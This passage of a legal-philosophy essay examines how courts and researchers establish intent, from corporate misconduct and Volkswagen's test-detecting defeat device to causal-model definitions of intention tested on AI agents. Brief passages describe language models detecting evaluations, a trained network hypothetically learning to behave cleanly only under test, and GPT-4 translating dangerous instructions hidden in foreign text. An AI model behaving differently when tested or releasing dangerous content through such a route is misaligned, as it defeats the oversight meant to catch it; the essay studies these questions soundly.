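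Gordon and Edelman endorsed and applied systems intentionality, though *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) attributes this to the High Court as a whole. Justice Simon Steward adopted Gordon's reasons for finding the conduct unconscionable, and Justice Robert Beech-Jones agreed with the part of her judgment that sets out the theory, but neither discussed the theory himself. Edelman wrote that the reasoning applies across civil and criminal law, and Bant argued the same of both judges' reasoning in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (2024), an email to other legal scholars. That view does not yet bind criminal courts, because most of the judges decided the case on narrower grounds.

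### Before and after

A company's records often let a court make a real comparison instead of a hypothetical one, because the company makes the same kind of decision thousands of times and changes its rules on a known date. Captain Cook College had seen the effect of a missing safeguard before it removed its own. In late 2014 it investigated another provider, Sero, which delivered the college's courses without withdrawing absent students. About 84% of Sero's students had passed the deadline without ever logging in, compared with 21% of the college's own.

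The figures from after September 7 show what the safeguards had been preventing, but not why managers removed them. The Sero results are better evidence of the managers' reasons because managers discussed those results nine months before the change. An internal presentation in August 2015 also called the safeguards "unnecessary barriers" to enrollment, and another manager urged the chief executive to keep them. These facts make it hard to believe that the college expected only committed students to benefit.

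The college removed both safeguards on the same day, so the totals don't show how much each removal contributed. Agents who had gone elsewhere also returned, and some of the people they signed up might otherwise have incurred the same debt at a rival college. Still, the trial judge found that the two changes were a substantial cause of the increase, and the college did not challenge this in the High Court.

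A complaint gives a company new information, so its response can help show whether it was ignorant or indifferent. By October 2015, employees were pointing out at a management meeting that many students were not using the learning system. That month, the government also published guidance saying it expected colleges to cancel the enrollments of students they could not contact. If the college had simply misjudged the effect of its new process, it would probably have reversed the change or at least stopped claiming the money, but it did neither.

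How a company pays people can also be evidence of intent. The agents left when the safeguards cost them commission and returned when the college removed the safeguards, which is good evidence of what motivated them. It is weaker evidence of what the college intended, because the college earned its own fee at the deadline and so had an ordinary reason to pay the agents then. Suppose the college had tried paying commission only when students completed a unit, and the fake enrollments had stopped. If managers had known this and still restored the old commission, it would be much harder to call the fake enrollments an accident.

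### Carelessness and hindsight

The college argued that unconscionability should not cover "imperfect systems or carelessness". This is a good objection to Gordon's claim that systems are inherently purposive. A safeguard may disappear because the employee who ran it retired, or because new software left it out. The remaining system will have predictable effects that nobody designed it to have. Even a carefully designed system has by-products, such as the smoke from a steel mill.

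Bant's side can fairly reply that companies use this excuse too easily. *Corporate evil* describes how they explain even repeated and serious wrongdoing as "a problem with the system" or an "administrative error". But this does not show that every system is purposive, so courts still need evidence that the company relied on the harmful effect or kept the system after learning of it. The trial judge drew a similar distinction when he said the case would have been "quite different" if the college had been trying to protect students and misjudged how to do it.

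Hindsight makes the problem worse. Once a court knows that 86.5% of the students who passed the deadline never logged in, the policy that let them through is bound to look like a plan. Gordon accepted that nobody could have known the actual figures on September 7 and relied instead on what the college knew beforehand, including the Sero results and data from May 2015 showing that about half of students recruited by agents were being withdrawn before the first deadline. Australian consumer law also forbids a court to consider circumstances that were not reasonably foreseeable at the time. The rule helps, but judges who know the outcome may still overestimate how foreseeable that outcome was.

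The college still trained its agents, kept a register of complaints and sometimes dismissed agents or canceled debts. Edelman took these remaining precautions as a sign that the college did not want misconduct for its own sake. But the lower court had found no evidence that any of the college's officers believed these measures worked well enough to protect students.

### Results that nobody chose

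Edelman defended group intention with an example from Australian football, in which a team can score a point when an opponent knocks the ball through the posts. The team has scored, although none of its players did. Similarly, a company might intend a result that none of its employees intends. The example shows that rules can attribute an act to a group, but not that the group deserves blame for it. A rule is enough to credit a team with a point, but a penalty for intentional wrongdoing implies that the company could have chosen differently.

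A better argument for blaming the company is that it can review its policies and change them even when no single employee can. Employees who follow a policy without question may each assume that someone else has considered its effects. If courts look only for a guilty individual, a company can escape responsibility by dividing its decisions finely enough. The argument is most convincing after the company has been warned. Before that, it may be that nobody chose the harmful combination of policies or had reason to notice it, and calling it intentional would treat a failure of coordination as deliberate wrongdoing.

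*Productivity Partners* did not really test the theory on this point, because people had chosen the policy. Shortly before the trial, the college's chief executive, Ian Cook, admitted his part in the unconscionable conduct. Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of its parent company, had chaired the August 2015 meeting at which managers came to expect the changes, and he had supported them. He chose not to testify. An appeal court held that he did not understand the importance of the safeguards until he became the college's acting chief executive in November. The High Court disagreed, because he had taken part in discussions of the Sero results and so already knew what happened at a college without the safeguards.

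## When a program's behavior proves its maker's intent

Captain Cook College relied on employees to carry out its policies, and any of them could have misunderstood or ignored an instruction. A conventional computer program follows its code. If it behaves one way in a laboratory and another on the road, somebody probably wrote a rule with that effect, and the rule may show what its author wanted.

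### Decoy orders

Michael Coscia traded futures, contracts to buy or sell a commodity at a fixed price on a later date. He had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, build two programs that could place and cancel orders within milliseconds. They earned him $1.4 million over about ten weeks in 2011. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud and of spoofing, which Congress had banned in 2010 and defined as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". The judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit rejected his appeal in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

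The opinion describes one round of copper trading. Coscia wanted to sell five contracts at 32755, in the exchange's units, which was above the market price. His software placed that small order, then added large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. These made copper seem to be in demand, the price rose, and the five contracts sold. The software then canceled the large orders and did the reverse. It placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750, along with offers to sell 184 contracts at slightly higher prices, which made copper look plentiful. Once the small order was filled, it canceled the large ones. The round took about two-thirds of a second.

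Canceling orders is not suspicious in itself. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of theirs. Some legitimate orders include an instruction to cancel, such as a "fill-or-kill" order, which lapses unless it is filled completely and immediately. The judges replied that a trader who places a fill-or-kill order wants it to trade if that condition is met. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that when Coscia placed his large orders, he already intended to cancel them.

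Park was the prosecution's most useful witness. He testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The software canceled a large order after a short time, usually milliseconds. It also canceled the order if part of it traded, or if the small order on the other side traded completely.

Someone who really wants to buy 50 contracts is pleased when another trader sells him the first ten. Coscia's software cancelled the rest of the order when that happened. Under the test of failure, a trade on a large order was a failure of his plan. The software also cancelled the large orders after a small order was filled, which is even harder to explain innocently. A trader who wanted a large number of contracts at 32750 would still want them after selling five at 32755, but Coscia then wanted to buy only five at 32750.

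Coscia's trading records fit this account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Large orders might be harder to fill for ordinary reasons, so comparing his with other traders' large orders is more useful. About 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders stayed open for more than a second, but only 0.57% of Coscia's did. A compliance director at another exchange, where Coscia used the same software, testified that nobody else he had examined from that period canceled large and small orders at such different rates.

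When regulators asked Coscia why the software withdrew large orders that were about to trade but not small ones, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that canceling them reduced his risk, which was true, since his large orders sometimes exposed him to as much as $50 million. But a trader who is afraid of buying too much can place smaller orders. Reducing risk doesn't explain why he placed the large orders at all, but Park's testimony does.

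In the carjacking cases, courts had to work out what a defendant would have done if a driver had resisted. Coscia had arranged in advance what would happen if somebody accepted one of his large orders, and his software applied those instructions to more than 450,000 of them. A program can be better evidence of a conditional plan than anything a carjacker says or does, because it follows its instructions even where a person might have backed down.

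### Clean in the laboratory

In 2006, Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market. Supervisors realized that they could not meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants, and still attract enough buyers. Volkswagen accepted as true the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which describes how engineers working under these supervisors instead wrote software to detect official emissions tests.

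American regulators test cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car goes through a published sequence of speeds. When Volkswagen's software detected that sequence, it ran the car in a mode that met the emissions limit. On the road, it switched to a mode that weakened the emissions controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the limit.

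Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by testing three diesel cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens, and their emissions reached about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014.

The gap did not prove cheating, because a car on the road may climb hills, accelerate hard or have a faulty part. Volkswagen told regulators that driving patterns and technical problems were to blame. The California Air Resources Board ran further tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen offered repairs and more explanations, but regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told the board that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer. Two weeks later a supervisor admitted that Volkswagen had installed a "defeat device", the legal term for such software.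 Regulators had used the cars' behavior to put pressure on the company, but they learned the cause from its employees.

The details of the software ruled out the innocent explanations. A steep hill can make an engine pollute more, but that doesn't explain why the software checked whether the car's speeds matched a government test. When parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012, engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the exhaust system. They had the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they also had the software check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer.

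Protecting an exhaust system is a legitimate aim, and American law makes an exception for controls that a car needs to prevent damage. But a control designed to protect the exhaust system would respond to strain on it, in the laboratory as well as on the road. There is no obvious engineering reason for a car to clean its exhaust only while the steering wheel is still.

There was also direct evidence of intent at Volkswagen. In May 2006, an engineer warned colleagues that similar software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, existed purely to beat the tests and could not be used. That November, a supervisor approved the project anyway and told those at the meeting, in substance, not to get caught. Audi's engineers also had a commercial motive. Their larger engines used a urea solution called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides, and using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank and a bigger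 trunk. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts these cars' emissions at up to nine times the standard.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars, and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. It admitted that its employees had put the software in about 585,000 cars and that it was legally responsible for what they did.

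### When a gap is not enough

About 1.6 million people brought similar claims in England against other car makers. In the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), Lady Justice Cockerill examined sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Both sides agreed that the laboratory limits did not apply on the road, so exceeding them there was not in itself unlawful.

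Cockerill held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and operate with the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during a test than outside it. She described this purpose as objective, but also required an intention to make the controls behave differently under test. Showing that they worked less well on the road was not enough. According to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, only three of the 20 sample vehicles had defeat devices under her definition, one from Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën. Under a broader definition that did not depend on purpose, she would have found defeat devices in cars from all five makers. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that Mercedes and the owner of Peugeot and Citroën were considering appeals in July 2026.

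Suppose a car's emissions controls ease off in freezing weather to protect the engine. The car will pollute more on a winter road than in a warm laboratory, but it will also pollute more if engineers chill the laboratory and run the same test. A car with Volkswagen's software would stay clean in the cold laboratory because it responds to the test, not the temperature. In principle, then, changing one condition at a time separates the two designs. In practice, Cockerill found test results difficult to interpret and was not entirely satisfied with any method of isolating the effect of a single setting.

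Even a perfect experiment could not rule out that a manufacturer's stated reason is an excuse. A manufacturer might choose a temperature threshold because it knows official tests are always warm, then claim the threshold protects the engine. Its cars would behave exactly like those of an honest manufacturer that chose the same threshold, so only the engineers' emails or testimony could reveal the difference.

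### Ether at 250 times the market price

The company B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on an exchange in Singapore. On April 19, 2017, its software sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. The price was roughly 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

The trouble began six days earlier, when Quoine, which ran the exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to update them in its own trading program, which placed most of the exchange's orders. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. As the old orders ran out, the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Meanwhile, B2C2's software had too few orders to calculate a price from. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback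 price of 10 bitcoin per ether for that case, so the software offered ether at about that price and the exchange matched the orders.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake because they had never expected to pay a price so far from the market rate. Such a mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, and sometimes if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening. If courts considered only what people knew when the trades happened, anyone who traded by computer would be immune from the rule.

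In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the code. They reasoned that the software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what he had programmed it to do. They asked whether he had written it knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the price it offered, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. They would also have counted anything he learned before the trades took place, so a programmer who discovers another trader's mistake and leaves the software running to exploit it can't rely on having written the code innocently.

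They found no such knowledge or plan. Without a fallback price, the software would have stopped working whenever the exchange ran short of orders. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, and he had lowered it twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The reductions can also be read against him, because he wanted a price low enough not to trigger the exchange's automatic halt on trading. The trial judge accepted his reasons and called the design opportunistic but not sinister. On the morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an urgent email about a "major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought that a man who had planned to exploit such a failure would not have reacted this way, which seems fair, since he would have had little to gain by alerting the exchange.

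The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. That holding was enough to defeat part of Quoine's defense, regardless of what Boonen knew.

Quoine had asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the trades. The majority called this "wholly artificial", because both sides had chosen to trade by computer and had given up the chance to review each deal. Jonathan Mance, who as Lord Mance had doubted the but-for test in the *Eclairs* case, dissented. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and relied on Boonen's email as proof that Boonen immediately recognized a serious error. Mance objected that the majority's test would require a programmer either to foresee the particular error or to know that every trade at that price must be a mistake.

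Mance's hypothetical is a good argument for giving the bitcoin back, but it is poor evidence of what Boonen intended, because a person can recognize an accident immediately without having planned for it.

### From the rule to its author

The Singapore judges knew how B2C2's software responded to an empty market and who had chosen that response, but they found no bad intent because the fallback price had an ordinary use. The West Virginia researchers had found highly suspicious behavior but had not seen the code, so they could not say who had caused it or why. The prosecutors in *Coscia* had a witness who could explain the rule, a defendant who had asked for it, and a pattern of canceling that had no convincing innocent purpose.

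Few prosecutors will have testimony like Park's, and Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, stresses how much Coscia's conviction depended on it. He imagines a program that trades honestly 90% of the time and spoofs the other 10%. Its owner could point to hundreds of thousands of genuine trades, and the overall fill rates would look much less damning than Coscia's. Investigators who could read the code might still find the rule that starts the spoofing, but they could easily miss it if they had only the statistics.

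### When nobody wrote the rule

A developer who trains an AI system does not write each of its responses. Bathaee describes a trading system built from neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from data. Its designer gives it stock prices, news and a Twitter account, and tells it to maximize profit. It learns to place many orders and withdraw some of them, and to repost news articles before and after it trades. When a stock crashes and the system makes money, investors accuse the designer of manipulating the market. He replies that he never designed the system to place fake orders or repost articles, and that he was surprised when it learned to use the Twitter account that way.

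No equivalent of Park exists to contradict the creator. Bathaee thinks that failing to forbid such conduct would probably be negligence, which is not enough for fraud. He concludes that creators of such systems will almost never be liable if liability depends on whether they intended the effect.

That argument is convincing if the designer has only just released the system, but some of the evidence is still available. Bathaee accepts that investigators can probe some opaque systems to learn roughly which information affects their decisions. They could put his trading system in a simulated market, let its large orders begin to trade, and see whether it withdraws them. They could also test innocent explanations, for example by holding prices steady to see whether the system is only reacting to price changes. Such experiments can show that a learned response has no plausible innocent use, but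 not that a person chose it, because training may have produced it without anybody's knowledge.

The reasoning in *Quoine* is also harder to apply to trained networks. The court treated "always gives the same output" and "does only what the programmer told it to do" as the same property. They often go together in handwritten software, but a developer can set a trained network to give identical answers every time even though nobody chose those answers. The court was justified in examining Boonen's state of mind because he wrote the rule, not because the software was consistent. The trial judge expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* concentrates on systems whose output can vary, but a perfectly consistent network raises the same problem.

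Suppose that Volkswagen had trained a network to control its engines, penalizing it for nitrogen oxides in laboratory tests and rewarding it for saving AdBlue everywhere. The network might learn to clean the exhaust only when the steering wheel was still. Its cars would then behave much like the real ones, and the same experiments would detect this. (Some language models can also tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.) But the engineers might have penalized laboratory emissions only because they had no measurements from the road. Or they might have chosen that training method hoping to get a defeat device without writing one, and the code would contain no evidence of that intent.

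An investigator would have to ask why the engineers trained the network as they did and what they learned before selling the cars. Engineers who saw the road emissions and changed nothing would be like the programmer who notices a mistake and leaves his software running. Engineers who never measured the road emissions might only have been careless, unless they normally ran road tests and skipped them for this engine.

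## Defining intention so that it can be tested in an AI system

An investigator with a trained network has no handwritten rule to read but can change the network's circumstances and run it again. It is hard to know which circumstance to change and what response would count as evidence of an aim. Computer scientists have approached this by stating the test of failure mathematically. Under that test, a person intended a result if the action would have failed without it. The mathematical versions usually reverse the hypothetical, so that a person intended a result if there would have been no point in acting had the result been certain to happen anyway.

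### A diagram of a decision

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys a neighbor's car, as he knew it would. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use this example to introduce causal influence models, which are diagrams of a decision and its effects. A slightly fuller version of Bob's diagram looks like this:

```
Bob's decision → insurance payment → Bob's utility
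Bob's decision → loss of the garage → Bob's utility
Bob's decision → destruction of the neighbor's car
```

Each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. No arrow connects the car to utility, because Bob doesn't care what happens to the car. Equations describe the relationships the arrows show, such as "the insurer pays if Bob lights the fire and otherwise pays nothing". An equation can also include chance, for example if the insurer might reject the claim.

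An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. For example, we could stipulate that the insurer pays no matter what Bob does, and then work out how well he would do by leaving the garage alone. Learning that the insurer has paid would be good evidence of a fire, but stipulating the payment is not, because the payment then no longer depends on whether there was a fire.

### Two victims and one bomb

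Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, built an earlier definition on models of this kind. They assume that an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. They then define intending to *affect* an outcome. Their test compares the action with an alternative, while holding the outcome at the value it would have if the agent took the action. If the alternative is then at least as good as the action, the agent acted in order to affect that outcome.

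The definition needs refining when an agent has more than one reason. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Suppose that he values each death at 50 and cares about nothing else. If Rufus were certain to die of a heart attack anyway, leaving the bomb at home would be worth 50 and planting it 100, so Louis would still plant it. He would also plant it if Sibella were the one certain to die anyway. Tested one at a time, neither death seems intended, though he wants both. The but-for test had the same problem with the pregnant employee who was also late ten times.

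Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this problem by letting us fix several outcomes together. If both deaths were certain, Louis would gain nothing from the bomb, so he intended both. They also require the set of fixed outcomes to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would have made the bomb pointless. Suppose Louis had wanted only Rufus dead. Fixing both deaths would still make the bomb pointless, but so would fixing Rufus's death alone, which makes Sibella's death a side effect.

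The result can also depend on the reference set, which is the set of alternatives we compare with the action. For example, a philanthropist might have three options: a program that supports five schools and four clinics, a rival program that supports two schools and five clinics, and doing nothing. He values each school and clinic at 1, and running either program costs him 1. He chooses the program with five schools, for a net value of 8.

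If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intended to support both schools and clinics. Doing nothing would have been worth only 5 if the five schools were certain to get support anyway, and only 4 if the four clinics were, so his choice becomes pointless only when both are certain. Adding the rival program to the reference set changes the answer. With the five schools certain, he would switch to the rival for its extra clinic and get 9. Fixing the schools is then enough by itself to change his choice, so minimality removes the clinics, and we have to conclude that he never intended to support any clinics. That is absurd, so here the reference set should contain only doing nothing. In other cases they include what society sees as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about what belongs in the set, much as Gorsuch and Alito disagreed in *Bostock* about whom to compare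 with a gay employee.

So far the definition identifies what the agent was trying to affect, but not which outcome the agent wanted. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies during the operation, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an intended outcome must be the one the agent considers best among those the action could produce.

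Ward and colleagues found a fault in this last step. They describe a system that recommends videos and gets utility when a person watches. It gets the most utility when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, but it has no way to make that happen. Because a sleeping viewer is the best outcome, the definition wrongly implies that the system intends people to watch when they are asleep, but not when they stay awake and watch because of its recommendations. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a related oddity, since their definition implies that anyone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot. They thought "hopes" was a better word.

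### Bob's garage

Ward and colleagues keep the idea of fixing outcomes but drop the requirement that an intended outcome be the best possible one. Instead, they pick out the circumstances in which the agent's choice was aimed at the outcome. In simplified notation, their definition rests on this inequality:

**EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in W)**

EU is expected utility, π is the agent's policy (its rule for what to do in each situation), and π′ is an alternative policy from the reference set. Y is a set of outcomes that includes the one we are asking about, and W is the set of circumstances in which we fix those outcomes. "With Y fixed in W" means that, in those circumstances, each outcome in Y turns out as it would have under π, even though the agent follows π′.

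The inequality therefore holds if the alternative would have been at least as good for the agent had it also come with these outcomes. For the agent to have intended an outcome, the actual circumstances must be among those listed for it in W. Both Y and W must also be minimal, so that removing anything from either would make the inequality false. Minimality removes from W the circumstance in which the viewer is asleep with the app running, because a sleeping viewer will "watch" whatever the system recommends, so fixing the outcome there changes nothing.

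Suppose Bob's insurance pays 100 for the fire and the garage is worth 60 to him. Burning it gains him 40, and leaving it alone gains him 0.

| Outcome that we fix in advance | Burning the garage | Leaving it alone | Is leaving it alone at least as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | No |
| Insurer pays | 40 | 100 | Yes |
| Neighbor's car burns | 40 | 0 | No |
| Insurer pays and car burns | 40 | 100 | Yes, but the payment alone is enough |

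If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would do better to keep his garage, so he intended to get the payment. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The ordinary test of failure gives the same answers, because his plan fails if the insurer refuses to pay but not if the car survives.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the agent's utility, and the diagram has no such path through the car. They also prove a converse, that for any outcome on such a path, there are some equations under which the agent would intend it. Under other equations, the agent may not. The loss of the garage is on such a path, but if we hold that loss fixed and Bob does nothing, he ends up with −60, so under this diagram he didn't intend to lose the garage.

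That last result is suspicious, since the insurer pays *because* the garage has burned down. If we redraw the diagram so that the loss of the garage causes the payment, holding the loss fixed also guarantees the payment. Leaving the garage alone then yields 100 minus 60, or 40, the same as burning it. Under this diagram, Bob intended to destroy the garage as a means of getting paid. This is the right answer, and it matches the rule that someone who intends an end also intends the necessary means, but we got it only by changing an arrow in the diagram.

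Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the choice of variables in a causal model can matter as much as the causal links between them. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. An onlooker diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching the five. If the model treats hitting the man and his death as separate variables, the onlooker intended to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the onlooker intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate if the onlooker can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. In a trial, the defense would want separate variables and the prosecution would want one, and calculation couldn't settle which to use.

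### Adding oblique intent

Neither definition covers oblique intent, so a court that used either one to define murder would have to acquit a man who bombed a plane for the insurance money, knowing the passengers would die.

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) defines oblique intent using two probabilities. If an agent directly intends some other outcome, a side effect is obliquely intended when its probability is above a threshold C, either given the action or given that the action achieves its purpose. The second condition follows the Law Commission's 1993 proposal. Ashton applies both conditions to a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers' deaths fail the first condition but meet the second whatever the threshold.

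Neither probability depends on the agent's utility. This is useful for AI systems, because an investigator may be able to estimate how likely a system thought a side effect was without knowing what the system was trying to achieve. (For the second probability, the investigator does have to know which outcome the system intended.)

Ashton leaves C open, and the English standard of virtual certainty does not supply a number. The definition also has some awkward results. It counts trivial side effects, so the bomber, who could have spent the day shopping, obliquely intended not to go shopping. It also may not protect J.C. Smith's father, who throws his child out of a burning house to save the child's life. The result depends on how the variables are defined, because Ashton does not let the same variable be both directly and obliquely intended. If one variable describes the child's condition,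 from unhurt to dead, the father is trying to affect that variable and so does not obliquely intend the injury. He does obliquely intend it if survival and injury are separate variables.

Ashton had also drafted a definition of *direct* intent for algorithms, which seems too broad. An agent with no identifiable aim could meet the definition if the agent foresaw the result and had an alternative less likely to cause it. He defended this with the example of someone who fires a gun at a person's head, where a court would hardly need further proof of an aim. But under this definition Bob would directly intend to destroy the car, because he foresaw that it would burn and could have left the garage alone. A dental patient would also directly intend the pain, which Ashton himself classifies as obliquely intended.

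His list of requirements for any such definition has been more influential. The 2021 draft has twelve, and Ward and colleagues work with seven:

1. The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result.
2. The result need not be likely.
3. What counts is the agent's own view of what is foreseeable and what causes what.
4. Intent does not depend on success.
5. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.
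6. Nearly certain side effects can be obliquely intended.
7. An agent intends the result of a future action only if it is committed to taking that action.

Their definition meets all of these except the sixth. It meets the seventh because it applies to a whole policy, which already includes what the agent will do later.

The seventh requirement resembles conditional intent. Ashton notes that a future commitment is hard to prove in a person but might be easier to prove in an algorithm that no longer changes after its release, because an investigator can examine its workings. He also concludes that if there is any foreseeable situation in which the algorithm would intentionally do something criminal, it already has that intent on the day its owner switches it on. That intent alone is not enough for a crime, just as a person who intends a carjacking but never acts on it has not committed one.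 His conclusion would still give developers a reason to find out what their systems would do in situations that have not yet come up.

### From beliefs to behavior

We could work out what Bob intended because we had stipulated what he believed and how much he valued his garage. Nobody can simply look these things up in a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore give another definition, which they call behavioral intention. An experimenter observes what the system does, then guarantees a certain outcome and observes the system again. If the system now follows a different policy, it behaviorally intended the outcome. In symbols, the condition is:

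**Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y fixed in W)**

M is a model of the system's actual situation, rather than of its beliefs about it. Γ stands for the system's way of adapting, so Γ(M) is the policy it follows in M. Y and W have the same meaning as before and must again be minimal, but the definition no longer includes utility.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system meets two assumptions. The first, robust optimality, is that the system adopts a policy with the highest possible expected utility under any intervention. The second is that it departs from its default policy only when it gains by doing so.

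Bob's case illustrates the proof. Suppose he puts away his matches once he is sure of the payment, but had not intended to get it in the sense of the earlier inequality. Then burning the garage must still be better than leaving it alone, even with the payment guaranteed. The guarantee can't have made burning any worse, because it fixes the payment at exactly what burning would have produced. By putting away his matches, Bob has therefore chosen the worse option, which a robustly optimal agent never does. So he must have intended to get the payment.

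To prove the other direction, suppose Bob did intend to get the payment. Once the payment is certain, leaving the garage alone is at least as good as burning it. If it is better, an optimal agent will switch. If the two are equally good, the other assumption implies that Bob returns to his default of not lighting fires.

Robust optimality is a demanding assumption that no person meets. Real agents change course because they are confused or distracted, and they carry on out of habit when there is no longer any point. A system may also fail to notice that the experimenter has guaranteed anything. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, comes close enough for their theorem to apply approximately, because it responds to changes in its prompt and is good at many different tasks. This seems generous, since a model could be excellent at both translation and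 programming without pursuing any consistent aim across the two. Ward and colleagues concede in their conclusion that it is unclear how far the assumption is true of language models.

### Coins, ambulances and bananas

Their demonstrations date from 2024 and are best read as illustrations of the method. The clearest uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level full of obstacles to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The program became good at the game, but when they moved the coin, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level.

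Ward and colleagues reinterpret this as a test of intention. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of the program, it could get the coin with almost no effort, but it still ran to the right. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for running there. Another program had trained on levels with coins in many different places. When it found a coin right in front of it, it no longer headed for the end of the level, so it intended to get the coin. On the original levels, both programs would run to the right and collect the coin, so nobody could tell them apart by watching, just as nobody could tell Kagan's two drivers apart until someone cleared the road.

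Ward and colleagues could not apply the full definition even in this simple game. It requires checking every set of outcomes that might include the coin, in case the program had several reasons for acting, which they accept is infeasible.

With GPT-4, they changed the prompt instead. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin. The model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew one unless he was allergic. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help, since it stopped telling him to seek help once help was coming.

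In another demonstration, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". When asked for a breakfast suggestion, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user had suggested an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first and then "banana", as one would expect if it intended the means as well as the end.

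The banana demonstration is more convincing than the one about the heart attack. Ward and colleagues had given the model its goal, so they could check whether their test identified it correctly. The apple served as a control, showing that mentioning a fruit was not enough to make the model stop hinting. The heart attack exchange has no such control. A user with an ambulance on the way has probably already spoken to an emergency operator, which might make it safer to discuss aspirin, whatever the model's goal. A useful control would have been another reassuring fact that did not guarantee medical help.

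They counted two answers as different policies only when the meaning differed, because a language model may word its answer differently each time. But they show only single exchanges, so readers cannot tell how often the model would have changed its answer without any intervention.

### A sentence that changes two things

Ward and colleagues include a case that goes wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a foreign-language text that contained instructions for making something dangerous, and it did. When the researchers repeated the request but had the user name the dangerous thing and say he already knew how to make it, the model refused.

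Applied literally, the behavioral definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make it. The outcome in question is the user's knowledge, and the model behaved differently once the user had that knowledge anyway.

They offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the foreign text with anything dangerous until the user named it. They compare this with an old philosophical example. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. In the same way, GPT-4 would not have intended to teach the user anything dangerous. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognized the instructions from the start but given more weight to being helpful, until naming the danger shifted the balance toward avoiding harm.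 In that case, they write, teaching the user may have been intentional.

Even on that explanation, "intentional" seems too strong if it means purpose. A translator who knows what a text will teach, but translates it only because the customer asked, acts with knowledge rather than purpose. The model's refusal doesn't fit a purpose of teaching either. Once the user had the knowledge, translating would no longer have served that purpose, but the model would have had no reason to refuse.

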